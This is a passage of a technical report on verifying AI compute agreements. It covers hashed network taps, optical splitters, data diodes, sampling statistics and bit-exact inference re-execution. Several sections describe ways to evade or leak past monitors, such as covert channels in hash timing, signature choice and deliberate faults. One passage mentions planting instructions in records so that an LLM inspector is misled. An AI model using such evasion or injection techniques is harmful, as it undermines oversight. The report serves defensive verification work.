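That is 1,260 petabytes, where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. A 28-terabyte disk cost about €500 in early 2026, so the operator would need 45,000 disks, costing about €22.5 million in total. Cankaya and colleagues put this at less than 1% of the cost of a data centre of that size. The price covers only the bare disks for one copy, not a backup or the servers to run them.

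If the device hashes every token's packet separately and each hash is 32 bytes long, the auditor receives:

2 × 10^8 hashes a second × 32 bytes × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^17 bytes

This is another 200 petabytes. At the same price, the auditor would need about 7,100 disks, costing some €3.6 million.

Cankaya and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound, because the calculation assumes every chip is busy all year and the operator stores data very wastefully. A standard packet holds up to 1,500 bytes, enough for seven of these 200-byte messages, but the calculation puts only one in each. It also leaves out compression. Most of the packaging is predictable, so the operator could rebuild it from a short record instead of storing it 200 million times a second. Storing only the tokens, at about three bytes each, would take 19 petabytes a year, which would fit on fewer than 700 disks.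 Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the auditor's share to two petabytes and make the hashes much harder to guess.

The bound applies only to text replies from chips of that speed, and newer chips produce tokens faster. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that customers' questions would add little, because each one travels as a single block without separate packaging for every token. But the calculation does not cover video, large file transfers or software updates, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre as an open research question.

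### What the taps would cost

The recording equipment appears to be cheap. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Hopper chips, worth about $10 million, sends out less than one gigabit a second when it serves text to customers. An ordinary network card can handle ten times that. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second, and Cankaya expects the taps to cost less than 0.01% of the value of the facility.

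Because the real mix of traffic is unknown, Cankaya also prices a system for 100 times as much traffic. It would need about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, at $5,000 each. It would also need 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The materials for these taps would cost $885,000 in total, excluding engineering, installation and guards. That is about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which Cankaya puts at about $9.3 billion, citing an estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

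Storage has a smaller margin for error. If a data centre sent and received 100 times as much traffic all year, the operator would have to keep about 237,000 petabytes. At €500 for each 28-terabyte disk, that would cost around €4.2 billion, nearly half the price of Colossus 1. The operator could avoid much of this cost by deleting data it can reproduce exactly, such as a public dataset it downloaded, or by agreeing on a shorter retention period. The system's low cost therefore depends on how much traffic the operator has to keep, and nobody has published measurements of that.

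A gateway failure can also be expensive. All traffic passes through the gateway, so the cluster is cut off from its customers when it breaks. Cankaya calculates that one 256-chip unit can earn about $100,000 a day, and concludes that the taps have to be at least as reliable as the network around them. Spare hardware in each tap would help achieve that reliability.

### Taps at the stock exchange

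Financial markets already use similar recording equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has installed dozens of FPGA-based taps to capture all traffic from traders who keep their computers in its data centre. Traders sometimes try to hide their activity, and regulators in Europe and the United States require complete, precisely timestamped records. Cankaya reports that commercial devices of this kind record at 10 to 400 gigabits a second with negligible delay.

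A useful flaw is also harder to plant in an FPGA than in an ordinary chip, because a saboteur at the factory does not know which circuits the buyer will configure later. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA-based network card approved for NATO networks up to SECRET level.

The stock exchange example shows that a tap can record fast traffic without losing any, even when the people being monitored would like to evade it. This example is weaker evidence for the rest of the gateway because the exchange runs the taps on its own network and is allowed to read what they record, so the taps don't have to hide the data from the party that relies on them. They also don't have to rewrite headers with random values that two rivals chose together.

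### Prototypes

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their design only in the Python simulation described earlier, where it ran at 39 megabits a second. They cite existing equipment to argue that reaching the speed of a real link is an engineering problem. A single server in Google's Espresso network processes 37 gigabits a second, and twelve copies of a published hashing circuit could process about 410 gigabits a second using roughly 13% of a $4,000 FPGA.

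In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes testing the hashing step on a server with 32 processor cores. The server received live traffic from a second machine at up to 400 gigabits a second and tried to hash every packet. Small packets are harder to keep up with because each packet takes some processing regardless of its size, and a full link carries 595 million packets a second when they are the smallest that Ethernet allows.

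Amodo first had to choose a hash. Simple checksums are fast, but it is easy to alter data without changing its checksum. In one example, changing a few characters of filler gives a payment of 9,000 to Alice the same checksum as a payment of 1,000. Short hashes are also unsuitable, because different packets will soon share one by chance. At 595 million packets a second, a 64-bit hash would produce its first accidental match after about nine seconds on average, while a 128-bit hash would take more than a thousand years.

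The table shows which of the remaining hashes kept up with the traffic. SipHash and AES-GMAC are keyed hashes, so computing them requires a secret key, while BLAKE3 needs no key.

| Packet size | SipHash and AES-GMAC | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 128 and 512 bytes | Too slow | Too slow |
| 1,500 and 4,096 bytes | Kept up | Too slow |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up |

The keyed hashes were faster, but they don't fit the gateway design well. The operator has to recompute every hash to check that the auditor's device sends out nothing else, and this requires the key. Neither SipHash nor AES-GMAC is meant to stop a dishonest operator who knows the key from finding two pieces of data with the same hash. The auditor could reveal each key after the hashes are on record, but then the operator would learn of a misbehaving device only after it had leaked something. The BLAKE3 results are therefore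 more relevant to a gateway, and BLAKE3 kept up only with the largest packets.

Small packets are also a problem. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, each packet carries one token and little more than 200 bytes, and at that size none of the hashes would be likely to keep up with a full 400-gigabit link. Keeping up would be easier on a boundary link of 100 gigabits a second, or if the service sent several tokens per packet. Hashing only the payload, without the headers, made almost no difference to speed, which directly supports the gateway.

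Amodo also tried a cheaper option, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. Its built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second, because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo concludes that large servers can hash traffic at full speed, but that a system with more than 10,000 links would probably need FPGAs or purpose-built chips. This limit matters mostly for taps on internal traffic, since the boundary has far fewer links. Amodo left an FPGA prototype for later work.

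*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* cites a related 2026 prototype from Amodo that uses network processors to limit how fast a tray of AI chips can exchange data with the rest of a cluster. The prototype restricts what the chips can do together but does not record their traffic.

The warden is further from completion than the hashing. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one directly into the circuits of an FPGA, which a treaty would probably require because NetWarden's commercial switch is more exposed to supply-chain tampering. Engineers still have to test the arrangement in which each side's processors check the other's. It is unclear, for example, how to raise an alarm securely when the processors disagree, or how to power the taps without creating a new route for attack.

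In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, judged that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready to deploy. David expects that if states signed a treaty to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until such tools allowed the centres to reopen.

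## How the outbound link protects both sides

The auditor relies on the gateway's hashes, so it wants to supply the tap, the part that computes them. But the tap handles readable traffic and has a fibre that leads off the site. If a rival state built it, the operator has to assume that it may send out secrets disguised as hashes, since a hash and an encrypted fragment of a model both look like random digits.

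In the system overview described earlier, Cankaya proposes a link that gives each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. If the operator instead screened every message before it left, the auditor would receive only what the operator chose to pass on.

### The path of a single hash

Suppose the tap has hashed a group of 100 packets and sends the 32-byte result out as pulses of light. Just beyond the tap, an optical splitter divides the light between two fibres, one leading to the auditor and the other to the operator. The operator computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two hashes. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the operator from using its fibre to interfere with the auditor's.

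The message contains no timestamp, because the tap could hide information in a timestamp's last digits. Instead, the operator and the auditor each record when the hash arrives.

A correct hash can still leak secret data through its timing or through variations in the light that carries it. The second fibre therefore leads to the operator's equipment, which resends the hashes as a new light signal, in batches or at random intervals, much as the active warden does for the cluster's own traffic.

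Now the operator's equipment is the last to handle the hash, so the auditor has to worry about the operator tampering with it. A second splitter sends a copy of the fresh signal back to the tap, which compares it with the original. Both sides then store the hash.

| What goes wrong | Who notices |
|---|---|
| The tap sends something other than the correct hash | The operator, whose own hash differs |
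| The tap hides a message in the timing or the light | Perhaps nobody, but the operator's equipment erases it |
| The operator's equipment changes or withholds a hash | The tap, from the returned copy |
| Somebody removes a hash further along the line | Neither side, from the splitters alone |
| The operator runs a cable around the tap | Neither side, without physical inspection |

A splitter copies light but cannot stop it. If the operator compared hashes only after re-sending them, the tap could replace a 32-byte hash with a 256-bit encryption key, which is the same length. The key would have left the cluster before the operator noticed. The operator's equipment delays hashes anyway, so it could hold each one until the comparison succeeds. Cankaya requires such a check in the auditing environment, where several computers examine the same records and nothing leaves until they agree. Aircraft,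 railways and spacecraft already use computers that compare results before acting on them, although usually to catch accidental faults rather than sabotage.

The tap also needs a way to report tampering, and its normal route to the auditor runs through the operator's equipment. Cankaya's taps sign their hashes, so an altered hash would arrive with an invalid signature. But many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, and a malicious tap could hide information in which one it chooses. A scheme with only one valid signature per message would prevent this. The operator could check each signature with the tap's public key but could not use that key to forge new ones.

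### Why the design avoids a jointly trusted chip

A single chip that both sides trusted could hash the traffic and send the result without any of these cross-checks. But it is hard to prove that such a chip has no hidden functions.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design through to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to avoid joint trust and mention several attacks. A saboteur could hide a flaw in a circuit design that the chipmaker bought from another firm, swap the piece of silicon inside the finished package, or alter the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Altering the dopants adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to detect even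 with an electron microscope. Software updates cannot repair such flaws once the chip is in use.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could review chip designs and test a few randomly chosen finished chips. This works better against widespread sabotage than against a single bad chip. If 1% of a batch had a flaw that the test always detected, inspectors who tested 100 chips would still miss it about 37% of the time. A saboteur who needs only one bad chip in the right gateway can keep the share of flawed chips far below 1%.

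Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences and applying the strictest to the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also suggest that neutral authorities carry out checks across borders. A gateway chip would presumably need the strictest defences, but putting them in place would take time. Cankaya writes that securing the supply chain of the signal processors in optical receivers takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies need to trust the processors.

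Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, so researchers have tried to build instruments that measure its radiation and keep the details hidden. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of work had produced prototypes but no viable and widely accepted system. Researchers had found it difficult to show that the electronics contained no hidden switches or side channels.

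Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s with about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have expected it to be used to inspect warheads, so a backdoor for that purpose is much less likely. But a processor that old is far too slow to hash the traffic on a 100-gigabit-per-second network link.

Other researchers have tried to avoid electronics altogether. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, designed passive sensors because an adversary can manipulate hardware even below the transistor level. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a proposal by Kemp and colleagues to protect a warhead's design with a physical hash that needs no electronics or software.

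A network tap needs a processor to hash digital traffic, but Cankaya limits the parts that both sides have to trust to simple optical components and physical enclosures. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibre cores, which either side can examine under a microscope. If a part needs a more thorough or destructive test, an inspector should be able to swap it out immediately and take it to a laboratory. Each side still needs processors that it trusts itself, and Cankaya acknowledges that protecting even these against every kind of software attack is difficult.

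### A single relay or a third party

A simpler system would use one relay that both sides accepted. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, divides that acceptance into two tests. In certification, the inspected side satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspecting side satisfies itself that the data is correct and complete. Both sides have to confirm that the equipment does everything they agreed on and nothing else.

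Visual inspection or X-rays may be enough for a simple instrument, but not for programmable parts. Brotz proposes comparing the output of each development stage with that of the stage before, from the written requirements to the finished circuit. In many cases the tools for such comparisons are still research projects or do not exist.

A relay bought from a neutral supplier still needs these tests. Brotz treats such equipment as belonging to whichever side last had sole control of it. If the operator receives the relay and keeps it in a storeroom until the auditor's engineers arrive, the auditor has to treat it as the operator's.

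A third party could also run the relay and guard it at all times, but both sides would then depend on its honesty and its ability to keep out hackers. If the relay hashed readable traffic, the third party would also have access to the operator's secrets. The danger is smaller if the third party only forwards hashes that the tap has already signed, because it could lose or delay them but not forge them. Cankaya gives a third party a different job in the auditing environment, supplying one of at least three sets of computers.

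How much protection the link needs depends on whom the auditor is dealing with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the third level, auditors assume that their monitoring works as intended, and they may miss a compromised hardware supply chain. A single certified relay between a company and its national regulator, for example, could suit that level.

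The fourth level must withstand cheats with extensive resources, and Brundage and colleagues think verifying an agreement between the United States and China may require it. A single relay would be hard to defend at that level. In January 2026, they considered neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet. They estimated, with high uncertainty, that the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

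### Data diodes in both directions

Splitters let each side check outgoing messages, but they don't stop an attacker from using the link to get in. A data diode prevents this because it can physically carry data in only one direction. A firewall can be set to allow only outgoing traffic, but an attacker who finds a flaw in its software may be able to change that setting.

In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a diode from about $70 of ordinary parts, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. They used an optical splitter to join two converters that connect copper network cables to fibre. The splitter sends the sender's light to the receiver and also back to the sender, because the connection otherwise fails to start. They covered the receiver's transmitter with electrical tape. Most diodes are in nuclear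 power plants and government networks that handle classified information.

A one-way outbound data diode would carry hashes and verdicts to the auditor and keep commands from reaching the cluster by the same route. The diode doesn't limit what goes out, so the operator still has to recompute every hash.

An inward diode would carry the auditor's challenges, which list the hashes for the auditing environment to check. That environment holds readable records, and the diode keeps them from leaving along the same fibre. Cankaya suggests a sending device with a laser but no light detector, and a receiving device without a laser. The $70 diode would match neither description, because its sender detects its own light and its receiver has a transmitter behind the tape. Cankaya would also let the operator place splitters on both sides of the diode to watch for any signal travelling backwards.

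Once a site has both diodes, data can travel both ways between it and the auditor. The challenge link should therefore end at the auditing environment and have no connection to the cluster. The operator can also check that each challenge contains only hashes already on record.

Brundage and colleagues propose a diode that would continuously send auditors a small amount of information that both sides had agreed on in advance, perhaps with a mathematical proof that the system works as specified. They suggest this could assure auditors that a data centre was still running an audited model and had not switched to training an unaudited one. The alternative they describe is to station auditors inside the company, as regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions. They list open-source diodes among their research priorities.

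Like the weekly verdict, a constant stream reveals nothing through its timing, and the auditor quickly notices if it stops. But even one byte a minute adds up to about half a megabyte a year, so the two sides have to agree on the content as well as the amount. The diode can't determine what the cluster is doing. Other equipment has to do that, and if that equipment is wrong, the diode will transmit the wrong answer.

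### Messages that never arrive

The receiving end of a diode cannot request that a lost message be resent. Story and den Besten measured how often transfers fail by sending terabytes of data through their diode. With netcat, a common program that has no protection against loss, 93.89% of transfers succeeded. Nearly all the losses occurred because the receiving program processed packets too slowly. In some cases, sending data more slowly made transfers less reliable.

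The program pydiode sends data redundantly and can detect failed transfers. Two earlier programs also proved reliable with the right settings. Both use forward error correction, which adds extra data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets.

Sending everything twice takes a lot of capacity. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples sends out up to 200 million packets a second, so with 100 packets to a hash, the tap produces:

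2 × 10^6 hashes a second × 32 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 0.5 gigabits a second

Story and den Besten's diode uses one-gigabit equipment, which could carry one copy of this stream but not quite two, even with no packaging overhead. A large cluster would need a faster diode, larger groups of packets or error correction.

An operator could also deliberately remove the hash of forbidden traffic and blame the line for the loss. Cankaya suggests that the tap could protect against this by signing a running summary of all its hashes, using a structure called a Merkle mountain range. Suppose the tap has sent hashes A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together, does the same with C and D, and then hashes the two results together to produce a single value called the root. Changing or removing any of the four would change the root. The tap can add new hashes without rebuilding the whole structure.

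The auditor cannot reproduce the signed root from only A, B and D. An accidental loss is easy to repair because the operator can resend its copy of C and the auditor can check it against the root. An operator who removed C deliberately would have to supply it or explain why it could not.

The operator could also cut the whole line, and the auditor would then receive nothing. This gains the operator little if the tap keeps working, because the next summary to arrive will cover the hashes from that period. If the tap also loses power, the cluster should lose its outside connection.

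### Deliberate faults

If the operator blocks an incorrect hash, the auditor can still see that one is missing. A malicious tap could use the missing hash as a signal. For example, it could search the traffic for the name of a secret project and produce a wrong hash if the name appeared. Cankaya cites the cryptographers Yen and Joye for this kind of leak and counts each fault as one leaked bit. Both sides would agree on a maximum rate of faults, and a higher rate would trigger an investigation.

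A fault may leak more than one bit if the auditor can see which hash is missing. Suppose the agreement tolerates one fault a day. If the auditor learns only whether a day had a fault, the tap needs 256 days to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. But the tap in the example produces about 170 billion hashes a day, so the choice of which one to spoil conveys about 37 bits, enough to reveal the key in a week. To reduce the leak, the operator could withhold a full hour of hashes whenever one was wrong. That would leave only 24 choices a day, which convey fewer than five bits, but the auditor would also lose an hour of evidence with every accidental malfunction.

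The operator can abuse the same procedure by blocking a correct hash and claiming the tap made a mistake. With one tap, neither the operator nor the auditor can prove who is right. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several simple devices that come from different supply chains, compute the same hashes and check one another. If one device disagreed with the others and with the operator, it would probably be the faulty one. If all the devices agreed, the operator's claim would be much harder to believe.

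### Where the auditor's receiving station should stand

Cankaya has not settled where the auditor should receive the hashes. The link that carries hashes, challenges and verdicts needs protection against tampering along its whole length. One option Cankaya raises is a station representing the auditor in or near the operator's facility.

A station on the site would keep the link short enough to guard, and both sides would record nearly the same arrival times. But it would stand on ground that the operator controls. By Brotz's reasoning, the auditor could no longer treat the equipment as its own if the operator ever had sole control of it. A station in the auditor's own country avoids this problem, but the link may run for thousands of kilometres through places that neither side can watch. The splitters at the site can't record what happens along that route, so the auditor would depend on the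 tap's signatures and running summaries to detect changes or losses.

A local station also has to pass its data on, and the auditor would probably want to encrypt that connection. The operator couldn't read the encrypted messages, so it would need to be sure the station had no secrets to send. The station could sit just outside the guarded boundary, beyond the last splitter, and receive only the hashes and verdicts from the site that the operator has already checked.

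## How the auditor checks records it may not read

In a month, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would send the auditor about five trillion hashes but no readable text. To learn anything from the hashes, the auditor has to issue challenges, and Cankaya describes how a challenge would run from start to finish. The full design has not been built, although some of its parts exist.

### One challenge, step by step

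Suppose the auditor picks a hash at random and sends it through the inward data diode to the auditing environment. The operator supplies the readable traffic behind that hash, the technical details needed to repeat the computation, and the relevant part of a manifest, which is the operator's own account of the traffic. In the manifest, the operator might identify the traffic as the end of one customer's translation and the start of another's.

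The auditor doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the environment checks it against the traffic. The operator can also give the auditor a version of the manifest with only general labels, such as "reply" or "file download", so the auditor can challenge one kind of traffic. Without labels, the auditor has to challenge runs of neighbouring hashes long enough to contain whole files.

The computers in the environment first hash the supplied traffic and compare the result with the auditor's hash. If the hashes match, the computers reassemble the packets into a request and a reply, and run the declared model on the request to see whether it produces the recorded reply. Then they check whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. Finally, they compare their conclusions and release a verdict. For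 a clean record, the verdict can simply repeat the challenged hash. For a violation, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data, so the auditor knows which records to pursue without having read them.

Looking up a model on a list is mechanical, but recognising an influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that another language model could make that judgement. Hausenloy and Li have built such an inspector on top of Claude, but their demonstration only distinguished training from inference and estimated the model's size, using readings such as power and temperature. In the Agentic Witnessing protocol, the inspecting model can answer only true, false, unsure or error.

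An operator could try to fool such an inspector by planting instructions in the records it reads. But those instructions would have to keep working for years, because the auditor can challenge old hashes again with newer screening software for as long as the operator has to keep the data.

### What a failed challenge means

A challenge ends early if the operator can't produce the data or produces data with a different hash. In either case the operator has failed the challenge outright, whatever the reason.

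A mismatch in the re-execution is harder to interpret. The data is genuine, but the declared model gives a different reply. The operator may have used another model or described its software or hardware wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya treats a mismatch as grounds for an investigation, under a procedure both sides agreed on beforehand.

If the computers in the environment disagree, no verdict leaves it and an investigation begins. The disagreement points to a fault or an attack inside the environment, but is not by itself evidence that the operator broke a rule.

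### Three computers and their helpers

The environment consists of at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Optical splitters feed the same inputs to all of them. The clusters should come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all of them would let an attacker corrupt them together.

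Two clusters would be enough to block a leak or a false verdict, since each side could rely on its own. But if they disagreed, neither side could show whose machine was wrong. A third cluster gives investigators a point of comparison. Cankaya wants all the clusters to agree before anything leaves, so two can't outvote the third. An operator could therefore use its own cluster to block every unwelcome verdict, but each disagreement would be visible and would start an investigation.

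Each side also has reason to distrust its own equipment, because running a large language model takes fast chips and a lot of software, and nobody can be confident that all of it is free of flaws. Cankaya proposes splitting the work between a small trusted controller and a fast untrusted machine. The controller does only simple jobs, such as comparing results and checking that both sides have signed a program, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its logic is correct.

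The controller sends the fast machine the inputs of a computation but not the result that the operator recorded. Even if a hacker has taken over the fast machine, it therefore has to do the computation to return a matching result. The controller then compares the two results itself.

The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting the processor's output leave. The prototype sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, and rival states would be unlikely to accept one.

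### Warhead inspections

The warhead instruments described earlier rely on an information barrier, equipment that analyses the radiation measurements and shows the inspectors only a conclusion.

Cankaya cites two of these systems. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect fully. It analyses the detector's data and releases only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum in an isolated environment.

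Both systems show that engineers can build a machine that examines a secret and releases one answer. Their task was much easier than an AI auditing environment's would be, because a radiation measurement stays the same from one inspection to the next, while an AI auditor needs to run large models and change the screening software when the rules change. Kütt and Glaser found no widely accepted system even for the simpler task.

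### On the operator's site or somewhere else

Cankaya's main version puts the environment inside the operator's data centre so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But every monitored data centre then needs its own environment, and each one is another place where secrets could leak.

Harack and colleagues proposed checking records in a neutral data centre. Sharing one such facility would leave fewer places to guard, but each operator would have to send it readable records, or encrypted ones along with their keys. Cankaya leaves open which transfer method a state would consider secure enough. A break-in could also expose several operators' records at once.

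The environment needs stricter protection than the cluster, wherever it is located. A very slow leak from the cluster may not matter much, because an operator hiding a large AI workload needs to move a lot of data. But the auditor's own programmable computers inside the environment handle model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The environment may fill only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the equipment, power it or feed data into it securely.

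### How many records to check

Re-executing everything would require about as much computing as the cluster itself, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record has a probability of 1 − p of being genuine. The probability that n independent choices all turn out to be genuine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The auditor catches the operator in every other case, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

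P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks and one false record in every thousand, this gives:

P = 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

The formula doesn't include the size of the cluster, so 3,000 checks work equally well on ten million records or ten billion. The table gives results for other samples.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% false rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% false rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
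| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

For 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly 3/p checks, so catching a rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

The formula limits the share of false records, not their number. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. A false rate of 0.1% would be 17 million requests a day, which may be enough for an influence campaign. If a single request would be a serious violation, sampling is nearly useless, because 3,000 checks would have about a one in six million chance of finding it.

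The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which records the auditor will choose. The hashes help because the operator has to commit to every record before it learns which ones the auditor chose. Work that never crossed the gateway has no hash, so no number of checks will find it.

Another assumption is that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check does so only half the time, p in the formula becomes p/2, and the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

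The auditor's choices also have to be independent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) bases a cost estimate on checking 50 batches of 64 requests each, where a batch is a set of requests that the chips process together. The paper counts these as 3,200 separate checks and calculates a 96% chance of catching a 0.1% false rate. That holds if the false requests are scattered across batches. If the operator concentrates them in one batch out of every thousand, the auditor has made only 50 independent choices, and the chance falls to about 5%. Choosing single requests from many different batches would avoid this, but the auditor may have to re-execute much of each batch to check one request.

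False alarms can also make a real violation harder to find. If 1% of accurate records failed re-execution, 3,000 checks would produce about 30 false alarms.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round the numbers in an AI model after almost every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

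A GPU splits long sums among many units that work at the same time. The order in which it combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together, and that order slightly changes the total. Sometimes two possible next tokens have such close scores that this small difference changes which one the model picks. Every later token is then based on a different text.

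*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and produced 80 different replies. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes tests in which only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the original token for token. An auditor who required identical text under such conditions would accuse many honest operators.

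### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues designed two checks that tolerate rounding errors. The first, Token-DiFR, relies on how a model's next token is chosen. The model scores every possible token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that always generates the same sequence. If the operator records the seed, the auditor can add the same noise, and an honest operator's tokens should differ from the auditor's only where rounding changed which token had the highest total.

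When the tokens differ, the auditor measures how far the operator's token scored below the auditor's own choice. Rounding usually produces a small gap, while a different model or setting tends to produce larger ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found on machines that were run honestly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The check could detect within 300 tokens that an operator had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest machines included different types of GPU, the standard version of the check couldn't reliably detect a slight increase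 in the largest model's randomness setting. Combining the gaps differently restored good results.

These results are more useful for detecting a repeated practice, such as serving a cheaper model to everyone, than for judging one record. Cankaya cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which the average reply has about 600 tokens. That is long enough to detect four-bit compression but too short to detect the subtler changes. The tokens that don't match also leave some room for hidden messages.

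The second check, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal numbers. The operator condenses them into a short fingerprint as the model runs, and the auditor computes its own fingerprint to compare. This check detected four-bit compression after only two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints can't show that the model generated the text. An operator could write any text, run the declared model over it and record valid fingerprints, so an auditor would want the token check as well.

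Both checks save time by giving the model the whole recorded reply at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it again. But this reveals the recorded tokens to the fast machine, so a hacker who controls that machine could invent scores that favour those tokens. The controller would have to withhold something else from the fast machine, such as the fingerprint of the internal numbers.

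### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya tried to remove the tolerance. In tests with standard software on NVIDIA GPUs, repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical numbers, even on different cards of the same type. The only exceptions in these tests occurred in software for certain compressed models. They came from atomic operations, in which parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in an order that changes from run to run.

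Cankaya concludes that an auditor can reproduce the exact result if the operator records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among its chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the chips read new requests and write replies in the same step, the operator also has to record the length of each request and the kind of work done on it.

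The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small language model. Each layer has two main parts. For the feed-forward part, the program matched every intermediate number produced by four types of GPU. For the more complicated attention part, it matched all 71 million numbers in a test with 4,000 tokens. It also matched a run through all 36 layers.

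The work has gaps on the H100, where NVIDIA's standard software sometimes uses undisclosed methods for short texts. In one step of a 100-token test, about 38% of the numbers differed. Cankaya has also not extended the program to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. The work covers only inference, and training software uses atomic operations in more places. The cause of the four mismatches in *Seal, Then Sample* is still unknown, so operators may also have to choose their software with care.

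When the auditor checks for an exact match, rounding errors can reveal a false batch size. If an operator declared a batch of 8 requests but ran 16, the last digits would usually be different. When Cankaya reran the work on another type of GPU without imitating the first, the differences between the chips hid this signal completely. An exact match gives only partial evidence about the rest of the batch, because some neighbouring batch sizes produced identical numbers and the content of the other requests never affected the reply. The auditor has to check the whole batch to learn what the other requests were.

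The computing load looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that checking 50 batches a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would keep about three high-end server processors busy, or at least 30 once the overhead of imitating a GPU is included. In the most demanding case, with 500 batches of very long texts, the same calculation gives at least 2,750 processors. The operator only needs to store a hash of one set of numbers from the end of the computation, rather than every intermediate number, because almost any earlier change would alter the hash.

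### Proofs instead of re-execution

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. For each challenged record, it then computes a proof that this model produced the recorded reply, which the auditor can check without learning the weights. Because the auditor's computers would no longer have to handle the operator's secrets, Cankaya treats such proofs as the fallback plan, to adopt if they become efficient enough.

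For some time the usual benchmark was zkLLM, published in 2024, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, but that assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes that one pass over the finished text can cover the whole request. If so, a GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 3,000 daily checks would need 28 GPUs from a fleet of 200,000.

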